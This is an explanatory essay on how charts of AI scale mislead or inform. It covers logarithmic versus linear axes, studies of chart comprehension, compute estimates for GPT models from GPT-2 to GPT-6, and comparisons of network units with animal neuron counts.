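OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) contains one of the best-known logarithmic charts in AI. The chart plots the training compute of prominent systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Compute grew 300,000-fold over this period, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, and doubled every 3.4 months. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations.

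The vertical axis has labels from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴. OpenAI later added a second chart that goes back to 1959 and has labels from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁴. An archived copy of the article has no linear version of either chart, but it might not have preserved a button for switching axes if the original page had one.

OpenAI's published calculations put AlexNet at about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, so a 300,000-fold increase gives about 1,700 for AlphaGo Zero. Google's translation system, one of the largest on the chart, used about 79. On a linear axis with AlphaGo Zero 17 centimetres above zero, the translation system would be at eight millimetres and AlexNet would be closer to zero than the width of a bacterium. The chart would appear to show almost no growth until 2017.

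On the logarithmic chart, OpenAI could identify four periods, each with its own explanation. Before 2012, for example, researchers rarely used graphics chips for machine learning, and from 2012 to 2014 most used between one and eight. The logarithmic axis was better for showing these periods, but it is less helpful for judging whether the trend could last, because each tenfold increase takes up the same space however much it costs.

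### Pictures without an axis

Some of the most widely shared comparisons of model size have no numerical axis. In late 2022 and early 2023, social media users circulated pictures of a small circle labelled GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, beside a huge one labelled GPT-4, with 100 trillion. The GPT-4 figure was false. *GPT-4*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reported that two such images had five million views on Twitter, and its writer took responsibility for the claim going viral. Futurism reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the number "complete bullshit" in an interview. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, posted a parody of the picture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*.

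Circles are a poor way to compare sizes even when the numbers are correct, because viewers cannot tell whether width or area represents the number. The ratio of 100 trillion to 175 billion is 571. If area represents parameters, the larger circle should be 24 times as wide as the smaller one. If width represents parameters, it should be 571 times as wide, which makes its area about 327,000 times as large. If circles are drawn by area and GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, an unconfirmed estimate, its circle would be only about three times as wide as GPT-3's.

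At Microsoft's Build conference in May 2024, the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, compared the supercomputer on which OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to a shark, the one for GPT-4 to an orca, and the newest one to a whale. He gave no numbers, and the animals stood for the computers rather than the models. A blue whale is three or four times as long as an orca and roughly 25 times as heavy, while a humpback is about twice as long and six times as heavy. The step from orca to whale could therefore mean anything from a doubling to a 25-fold increase, depending on the species and on whether the audience thought of length or weight.

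### How people read logarithmic charts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups of researchers tested how well the public understood logarithmic charts. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents either a linear or a logarithmic graph, assigned at random, of the country's total deaths up to 18 April 2020. They asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. In *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), the same researchers report that 84% answered correctly with the linear graph and 41% with the logarithmic one.

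A similar question about an invented disease produced a wider gap. The published regression implies that about 92% answered correctly with the linear graph and 10%, worse than guessing, with the logarithmic one. Most of the second group probably read the axis as linear, so they thought the flattening curve showed shrinking increases when the increases were growing.

Romano and colleagues also asked participants to forecast total deaths a week later. The average forecast was 63,429 in the linear group and 71,250 in the logarithmic group, while the actual number was 54,256. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers.

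The evidence that the axis changed people's attitudes is weaker. Romano and colleagues report that the logarithmic group worried less about the health crisis and had different policy preferences. But none of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level when the two groups were compared directly. They became significant only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including scores on the comprehension questions, and the axis had itself affected those scores.

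Two other studies disagree about whether logarithmic graphs change attitudes. Ryan and Evers (2020), in *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, found that people who saw logarithmic graphs considered COVID-19 less dangerous and supported measures against it less. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, showed 2,500 Canadians a linear graph, a logarithmic graph or no graph. They found essentially no difference in support for staying at home or expectations of when people could return to work. But 54% of their respondents gave stay-at-home rules the highest possible support, which left little room for a graph to change anything. The study also did not test comprehension.

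Scientific training does not remove the difficulty of reading logarithmic axes. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America with graphs that had either two linear or two logarithmic axes. On their overall measure, 93% interpreted the linear graphs correctly and 56% the logarithmic ones. The society sent the survey to about 8,000 addresses, and 988 responses came back, 623 of them complete, so the respondents may not be typical of ecologists. The comparison between graphs is still fair because the software assigned them at random.

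The mistakes were mainly about the rate of change rather than its direction. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2017) presented earlier results from the survey in *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers*. At least 98% of respondents could tell whether an animal population was rising or falling, whichever scale they saw. When asked which of two populations changed more steeply, 86% were right with a linear scale and 32% with a logarithmic one. When asked whether a change was speeding up or slowing down, 91% were right with a linear scale and 30% with a logarithmic one.

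In experiments, people make better predictions from graphs with logarithmic axes. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suggested that earlier studies conflicted because they set different tasks. The researchers gave 95 Lithuanian students graphs of invented case numbers in three countries and asked every student the same questions.

| Task | Correct, linear axis | Correct, logarithmic axis |
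|---|---|---|
| Read one value | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases increased more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

In the first task, the correct point was halfway between the labels for 100 and 1,000. The right answer was 300, but many students chose 500. A reader who makes the same mistake on a model-size chart would think a model plotted halfway between the labels for one billion and 100 billion parameters has about 50 billion instead of 10 billion. Computer science students did no better than language students at first. A short explanation reduced the errors on both axes, and the computer science students learned more from it.

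Other work supports this split between reading values and following trends. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that logarithmic axes gave people a more intuitive sense of where an epidemic was heading, at growth rates of around 31%. In *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data*, Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024) asked 311 people to look at sets of 20 small graphs and find the one whose curvature differed from the rest. Participants found it in 65% of trials with a logarithmic axis and 47% with a linear one. The linear axis was better for one of the six combinations of curves, so the advantage depends on which curves people are comparing. Robinson's dissertation, *Human Perception of Exponentially Increasing Data Displayed on a Log Scale*, found that people underestimated fast exponential growth when they extended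 it on a linear axis and did better on a logarithmic one. Their estimates of large values were less accurate on the logarithmic axis.

Logarithmic axes may not be the best design even for comparing ratios by eye. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) tested four ways of charting very large ranges. People read individual values about equally well with all four, but two of the alternatives were better than the logarithmic axis for estimating how many times larger one value was than another. On a chart of GPT models, printing the parameter counts or ratios beside the points is safer than relying on readers to estimate them from distances.

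### When to use ratios and when to use differences

Logarithmic axes show ratios, so they suit questions about growth rates. For example, if OpenAI's models grew by a higher percentage per month after GPT-2 than before it, their growth line on a logarithmic axis would be steeper after GPT-2. Logarithmic axes also suit power laws, such as those relating a model's excess loss to its size.

Differences are useful for questions about cost, energy and supply, because someone has to pay for or produce the whole additional amount. *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* estimates that one training run for GPT-3 would take 355 years on a single Nvidia V100 chip and cost at least $4.6 million at the cloud prices of the time. At 300 watts, the chip would use about 930 megawatt-hours in that time. With the same chips and prices, a run ten times as large would cost another $41 million and use another 8,400 megawatt-hours.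 The next factor of ten would add $414 million and 84,000 megawatt-hours, although the two steps are the same length on a logarithmic chart. The philosopher Toby Ord has criticised logarithmic charts of AI progress for making such increases easy to overlook.

Spending on hardware is also limited in absolute terms. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars and that the world's total hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. If spending had started at $5 million and grown tenfold each year, it would have reached $500 billion after five years, half of that budget. The next tenfold increase would have covered the same distance on a logarithmic axis as each earlier one, but would have required five times the budget.

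## Are GPT generations evenly spaced?

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic chart of training compute. The usual estimates are about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. By these estimates, GPT-3 took about 75 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 67 times as much as GPT-3. On a chart where each factor of ten spans five centimetres, the two steps would be about 9.4 and 9.1 centimetres long.

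The steps between generations are very unequal when measured as differences in compute. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP more than GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP more than GPT-3, an increase 67 times as large. On a linear axis with one centimetre for every 10²⁴ FLOP, GPT-4 is 20 centimetres above zero, GPT-3 is at 3 millimetres, and GPT-2 is at 0.04 millimetres, which is less than the thickness of a printed line.

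The number 67 appears twice because the number of operations grows by the same ratio at each step. If three models use a, ra and r²a operations, the differences between them are (r − 1)a and r(r − 1)a, so the second difference is r times the first. On a linear axis, any series that grows by a large constant ratio will always seem to have jumped suddenly at the latest step.

The even spacing also depends on what the chart plots. Parameters grew 117-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 but only about tenfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if the unconfirmed figure of 1.8 trillion is right. The first step took 15 months and the second took 34, so compute grew about 32-fold a year at first and 4.4-fold a year afterwards. If the horizontal axis shows dates instead of version numbers, the line through the three models is less steep after GPT-3.

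The figure for GPT-2 is also imprecise, because OpenAI did not publish the length of its training run. Transformer equates 10²⁷ FLOP with a million repeats of GPT-2's training, which implies about 10²¹ FLOP for a single run. By that estimate, GPT-3 used 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2.

### A hundredfold per whole number

In an OpenAI video about the training of GPT-4.5, a staff member described "the convention of each major number of GPT as a 100x increment", according to Lockwood's notes, published as *GPT 4.5*. The actual steps were a little smaller. GPT-4 took about 5,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, whereas two steps of 100x would have made it 10,000 times as much.

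If a whole version number means 100 times more compute, half a number means 10 times more. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, applied this rule when the company released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The review *GPT4.5* paraphrases it as a tenfold increase in compute for every 0.5 in the version number. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) quotes Karpathy as saying that the model had 10 times more pretraining compute than GPT-4 and that "everything is a little bit better", though not in ways that were easy to point to. The small improvements reminded him of a hackathon two years earlier, where participants had struggled to find prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5.

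In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Wildeford gives a slightly different version of the rule. He describes GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 as tenfold steps in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The two versions can give quite different figures. If better algorithms were equivalent to a threefold increase in compute, a tenfold step in effective compute would need only about 3.3 times as many operations.

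### How large was GPT-4.5?

OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model but did not publish its compute. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* also estimates it at about ten times GPT-4's compute, from roughly five times the parameters and twice the data, but warns that no released numbers support this. Ten times GPT-4's compute would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's table of large models lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only three times GPT-4's compute, and marks the figure as low-precision.

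The lower figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, appears to come from test scores. When Epoch AI tried that method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending on compute, Epoch AI assumed that the run used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, that would be between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the smallest and shortest of these runs would match the lower figure only if utilisation were about 21%. The hardware evidence favours Karpathy's tenfold figure, although the chip numbers are themselves estimates.

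Karpathy put GPT-4.5 half a generation ahead of the original GPT-4, but many users were disappointed, partly because they compared it with GPT-4o, the model they were using at the time. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so if GPT-4.5 took 2 × 10²⁶, it used about five times as much compute. Willison reports that OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the type of question. In Karpathy's small public poll, voters preferred GPT-4o on four prompts out of five. GPT-4.5 also cost developers 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token.

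### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or two and a half times GPT-4's compute, whereas a full generation conventionally means a hundredfold increase. This estimate would also make GPT-5 the first numbered GPT model with less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. The hardware estimates for GPT-4.5 are well above 5 × 10²⁵, but another estimate, 6.4 × 10²⁵, is so close to GPT-5's that the order could easily be wrong.

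Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives two main reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning had become a much better use of compute. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Around September 2024, they found ways to train models to reason at length, and Epoch AI estimates that this let them match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now get the same result for $20 million and $2 million. It calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate because the data are limited and the effect depends on the benchmark.

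The second reason is that the new methods would have taken longer to apply to GPT-4.5 than to a smaller model. Reinforcement learning requires many experiments and a large supply of good tasks, and a big model takes longer to attempt each task. OpenAI had little time, because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore trained a smaller model as far as its tasks, time and compute for experiments allowed.

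OpenAI also had too few chips for a hundredfold step. Transformer reports that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to stay on the old trend. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and would have had to commit around half of them for three months, when it also needed them to answer users and run experiments. He considered a hundredfold step every two years unrealistic because computing capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. A step every three years needs roughly fivefold annual growth, which is about how fast frontier training compute has grown. At that rate, compute would grow 49-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a full hundredfold step was not due until early 2026.

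OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that the numbers would mean something different. The reference page *GPT 5* records that in February 2025 he described GPT-3 and GPT-4 as products of pretraining and said that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would use reinforcement learning. Ten days later he announced that GPT-5 would combine several of the company's technologies, including its reasoning model o3. Epoch AI and Wildeford suggest that OpenAI had considered the name GPT-5 for the model it released as GPT-4.5. If so, the company based the number on the model's results as well as the amount of computation used to train it.

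OpenAI's overall compute use did not fall with the smaller final run. Epoch AI estimates, based on press reports of OpenAI's finances, that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. Once that stage used as much compute as pretraining, that growth could not continue, and further progress would again require larger training runs. Epoch AI also noted that OpenAI was about to receive many more chips, but that a shortage of good text or training tasks might still limit a larger run.

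OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later. The company said it trained the model in its largest training run ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). That agrees with Epoch AI's forecast, though neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI appears to have published a figure in FLOP. There does not seem to be even a public chip count for GPT-6.2, the update that followed.

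We can roughly estimate the training compute from the chips, which were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell models, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. (The article mentions 100,000 server racks at one point, but at 72 GPUs per rack, that would be over seven million GPUs.) At 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40% utilisation, 100,000 GPUs perform 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day. OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted, but two to four months would give a total of 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP at 16-bit precision, and up to 2 × 10²⁷ if OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic throughout.

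| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 4 × 10²¹ | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 75 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 67 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁶ | 3 to 30 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷, if the run lasted 2–4 months | 10 to 40 |

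On these assumptions, GPT-6 took 25 to 100 times as much compute as GPT-4, so it reached at most the level the convention set for GPT-5. The convention would require 10,000 times GPT-4's compute for GPT-6, or 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The same 100,000 chips would need more than 30 years for that many operations, even at 8-bit precision.

The calculation is also relevant to You's expectation that no new run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. He assumed at least 200,000 chips, but each Blackwell chip has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100. GPT-6 could have reached 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days at 16 bits or 58 days at 8 bits. Axios adds that other models had a significant role in supervising GPT-6's training, a first for OpenAI. That supervision also used compute, which a count of the final run may leave out.

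### Was GPT-5 a small step or a large one?

Wildeford judged GPT-5 to be an incremental improvement. Compared with other recent models, it scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on a test of software repairs, matched models from Google and xAI on graduate-level science questions, and did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Wildeford also compared GPT-5 with the trend, using the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. Before the release, Wildeford predicted 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, well within his range.

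Others, leaving out training compute, considered the leap from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5 as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. METR's measure supports both judgements, depending on which earlier model GPT-5 is compared with. METR's estimates are about nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months before GPT-5.

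| Comparison | Training compute | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 67 times | about 33 times |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | about 2.5 times | about 27 times |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | probably a decrease | – |
| o3 to GPT-5 | unknown | about 1.5 times |

The people who saw a small step and those who saw a leap were therefore answering different questions. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI released little that the public noticed apart from GPT-3.5. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3. Regular users already had most of the improvement before GPT-5 came out, and the same total gain feels smaller when it is spread over several releases.

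The choice of test also affects comparisons between whole-number generations. On MMLU, an exam-style test, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, a gain of 42.5 points that no later model could repeat because only 13.6 points were left. A test that was too hard for GPT-4 can show a large gain for GPT-5, but it would show little gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 because both would score near the bottom. Time horizons avoid this problem because they have no maximum, but they cover mainly software tasks and the estimates are imprecise. Wildeford's range was 1.4 to 4.4 hours.

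A large gain in ability is also poor evidence about size. GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers and the original GPT-4 could not, so some of the gain came from inference compute. A reader of tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* argued that later models have also had better post-training, and that without access to the base models it is very hard to tell how much the larger scale contributed.

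Some commentators instead argued from compute that scaling must have stopped producing worthwhile gains, because OpenAI had spent more than two years and billions of dollars and still could not offer a much larger model. GPT-6 is evidence that OpenAI could train a larger model, but its scores do not settle how much the extra compute helped. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives it 61 points on a broad index of ability, the same as the previous release, GPT-5.6 Sol, though GPT-6 costs two and a half times as much per token. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a lead of 166 to 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI announced the model as *GPT-6 Astra: A new generation of intelligence*. As with GPT-5, the improvement is much smaller when measured against the previous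 release than against the previous whole-numbered model.

### Version numbers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Up to GPT-4, a reader could use OpenAI's whole numbers to guess a model's training compute to within a factor of two. Since then, the increase over the previous generation has ranged from about 2.5 times for GPT-5 to between 10 and 40 times for GPT-6. The decimals are even less informative. By Karpathy's rule, GPT-5.6 should have taken 16 times as much compute as GPT-5, and GPT-6.2 should have taken 2.5 times as much as GPT-6. OpenAI has published nothing to support either figure, and an updated model may reuse most of an earlier model's pretraining.

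At Anthropic, names such as Opus and Sonnet are a better guide to scale than version numbers. The company sells models of several sizes under the same number, and Opus models are larger than Sonnet models. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Claude Sonnet 4, a ratio of three. Within the Sonnet line, its estimates are 3.6 × 10²⁵ for version 3.5, 3.4 × 10²⁵ for version 3.7 and 5 × 10²⁵ for version 4, which are equal within their margins of error. Epoch AI derived the estimate for version 3.5 from test scores and the one for 3.7 from remarks about cost, and it rates both version 4 figures as speculative. Kaplan has also said that outsiders usually overestimate Anthropic's compute, which is another reason for caution.

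Gemini's version number has gone up while estimated training compute went down. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released a few months later, took 1.6 × 10²⁵, about a third as much. Ultra was the largest model in its generation and Pro was a mid-sized one, so the two models differ in size tier as well as version. Epoch AI gives no specific estimates for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, but believes each took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

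## What do neuron counts show?

Neuron counts allow comparisons between artificial networks and animals. By the usual count, GPT-3 has about 4.7 million units, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or about 18,000 times as many. Counting connections instead makes the gap much smaller. Both comparisons depend on which part of a network corresponds to a brain cell.

### Counting the units in GPT-3

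The closest match to a neuron in a transformer is a hidden unit in the feed-forward block, since it takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, and each layer has four times that many hidden units, or 49,152. Its 96 layers have about 4.7 million in total.

Other counts are defensible. The numbers in the queries, keys and values are also weighted sums, although they do not pass through a function of their own. If every number produced by a table of weights counts as a unit, each layer has 9 × 12,288 units and the network has 10.6 million. GPT-3 also applies the same units separately to every token, so it computes 9.7 billion hidden-unit values for a full input of 2,048 tokens. It is not obvious whether a brain's neurons should be compared with the units or with these values.

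Each hidden unit has 12,288 incoming and 12,288 outgoing weights. Dividing GPT-3's total parameters by its number of hidden units gives a higher figure, about 37,000, because the total includes the weights in the attention blocks. In a brain, the connections between neurons are synapses, and common estimates of their number in the human brain range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Human brain | Brain ÷ GPT-3 |
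|---|---|---|---|
| Units or neurons | 4.7 million | 86 billion | 18,000 |
| Parameters or synapses | 175 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 570 to 5,700 |
| Connections per unit or neuron | 37,000 | 1,200 to 12,000 | 0.03 to 0.3 |

A parameter is only analogous to a synapse, because it is a single number that stays fixed once training ends, while a synapse is a living structure whose strength keeps changing. Neurons are also more complicated than units. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* describes research suggesting that a single neuron may be more like a deep network of five to eight layers. If one neuron were equivalent to 1,000 units, the brain's lead over GPT-3 in the first row would grow from 18,000 times to 18 million times.

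### The chart in *Deep Learning*

The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by the computer scientists Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, contains a chart of network size from 1950 onwards. Its vertical axis is logarithmic and shows the number of neurons. Twenty networks appear as points, from the perceptron of 1958 to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of 2014. Animals mark levels on the same axis: sponge, roundworm, leech, ant, bee, frog, octopus and human. (A sponge has no neurons and a logarithmic axis has no zero, so the sponge's position is arbitrary.)

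Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville calculated that networks had doubled in size about every 2.4 years since the introduction of hidden units. From this trend, they projected that without faster technology, no network would have as many neurons as a human brain until at least the 2050s. They were not surprised that networks with fewer neurons than a leech had failed at sophisticated problems, and noted that even the large networks of their day were smaller than a frog's nervous system.

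The trend has held up fairly well. If the line reaches 86 billion in 2056, it passes through about 2.6 million in 2020, 15 doublings earlier. GPT-3, with 4.7 million units, was about two years ahead of it. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to place. Each expert in DeepSeek-V3 has 2,048 hidden units, so the whole network has about 31 million, but only 1.1 million are active for any one token. The trend line is at 11 million for the end of 2024, when DeepSeek released the model. V3 was between three and four years ahead of the trend by total units and about eight years behind by active units. Its total is higher than a frog's neuron count (about 16 million), while its active count is close to a bee's (about a million).

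Comparing networks with animals by neuron count failed as a guide to ability. DeepSeek-V3 can write a computer program and summarise an article, and no frog or bee can do either. An octopus can't either, even though it has hundreds of millions of neurons, far more than V3 has units. The count may describe a network's structure reasonably well, but it gives almost no indication of which tasks the network can do.

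Neuron counts are also a poor way to compare networks. In a standard transformer, the number of hidden units is the number of parameters divided by three times the width, so a deep, narrow network has more units than a shallow, wide one with the same number of parameters. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* compares two networks with nearly the same number of parameters. One has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the same shape as GPT-2, and the other has 6 layers and a width of 4,288. The first has 307,200 hidden units and the second has 102,912, about a third as many, but their losses were within 3% of each other.

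Results like this favoured parameters as the standard measure, and researchers later turned to compute, which also reflects the amount of training text and most of the cost. Growth looks much faster when measured in parameters rather than neurons. GPT-3 has 15 times as many hidden units as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters. According to Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, growth in the size of language models accelerated at some point between 2016 and 2018, with parameter counts doubling every four to eight months. At that pace, parameters would multiply by between 12 and about 150 in the 2.4 years that the textbook's networks took to double their neurons.

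### Counting the cells in a brain

For decades, textbooks said that the human brain had 100 billion neurons, usually without a source. The neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed a faster way to count neurons, the isotropic fractionator. Researchers cut a brain into pieces and grind each piece in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. They stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, stain the DNA, count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope and scale up to the full volume. An antibody that attaches to the nuclei of neurons shows what share of the total they make up.

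*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) uses this method and reports an average of 86 billion neurons in the human brain. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, and 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer most associated with reasoning and planning.

Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain a linearly scaled-up primate brain. In rodents, neurons get larger as they become more numerous, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy. In primates, neurons stay about the same size, so a brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as heavy. By these rules, a 1.5-kilogram brain would have 12 billion neurons in a rodent and 93 billion in a primate. The actual human count is within about 8% of the primate prediction. "Linearly" refers to the relation between neuron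 count and brain mass, and she does not suggest that ability grows in proportion too.

The figure of 86 billion rests on four brains, all from men. Goriely (2024) calculated in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that such a small sample supports only a range of 73 to 99 billion for the average. A later study of five older women, using the same method, gave a range of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. This uncertainty hardly matters on the axis in *Deep Learning*, where 61 and 99 billion are a fifth of an order of magnitude apart. It matters more when comparing humans with other apes, whose neuron counts differ from ours by a factor of about three.

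Elephants complicate the link between neuron counts and intelligence. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human average. But 251 billion were in the cerebellum and only 5.6 billion in the cortex. Herculano-Houzel had previously proposed that cognitive ability depended on the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. The elephant is strong evidence against that proposal, and in the 2014 paper she and her colleagues defend a narrower version based on the cortex alone.

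Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale's cortex has 37.2 billion neurons, almost twice as many as the human cortex by the same method. They used stereology, counting cells in small, systematically chosen samples of thin tissue slices. From this evidence, they concluded that the number of cortical neurons does not explain why humans are cognitively superior.

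Herculano-Houzel's group has since disputed the whale figures. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025), Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in a species for which stereology had given 12.8 billion. They argue that the stereological studies sampled too little tissue. Their earlier work predicts only about 3 billion cortical neurons for the pilot whale.

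Undersampling does not fully explain the difference. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 198 neurons per brain, which would normally produce a random error of around 7%, and their ten whales all had between 29 and 46 billion neurons. An error large enough to turn 3 billion into 37 billion would have to be systematic. The fractionator may also be biased, because the antibody does not mark every type of neuron, and the minke result comes from half of one animal's brain. Still, the two methods give much closer results for humans than for whales, and the lower whale counts would fit the pattern of related land mammals. The lower figure seems more likely, but no one appears to have tested it by using the fractionator on a pilot whale.

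### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

| Species | Whole brain (billions of neurons) | Cortex (billions of neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 | 16 |
| Gorilla | 33 | 9 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 | 6–7 |
| African elephant | 257 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 57 | 3.2, or 12.8 by stereology |
| Long-finned pilot whale | – | 37.2 by stereology, about 3 predicted |

Humans have about 3.1 times as many neurons as chimpanzees in the whole brain, or half an order of magnitude more, and about 2.5 times as many in the cortex. The whole-brain estimates come from *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*, and the cortical ones from Herculano-Houzel, as quoted in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. On the chart in *Deep Learning*, a trend that doubles every 2.4 years would rise from the chimpanzee level to the human level in less than four years.

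Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, while humans have built cities and visited the Moon. Some people who think about the future of AI see this as a warning that a modest increase in scale can produce a huge increase in ability. If they are right, a threefold increase, which is much smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, could matter far more than it appears to on a logarithmic chart.

The gap may mean that ability rises steeply with the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel suggests that because neurons work in combination, ability might grow exponentially with their number, or jump when the number passes some threshold. She notes that gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, the same ratio as between humans and gorillas. Yet humans differ more from gorillas in ability than gorillas do from baboons, so equal ratios do not always bring equal gains. This is compatible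 with a threshold somewhere above the gorilla's neuron count, but the evidence is weak because the threshold is proposed to fit a single case.

Two other comparisons are evidence against the idea that having more neurons is enough to greatly increase ability. Gorillas have more cortical neurons than chimpanzees, but chimpanzees use tools much more often in the wild. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) reviews three studies in which the number of cortical neurons varied at least twofold between people, almost as much as the 2.5-fold difference between the average human and the average chimpanzee. If that difference were enough to explain the gap in ability between the species, some healthy adults should be vastly more capable than others, and they are not. Measurement error may account for part of the variation, and Herculano-Houzel warns that a relation across species need not hold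 within one.

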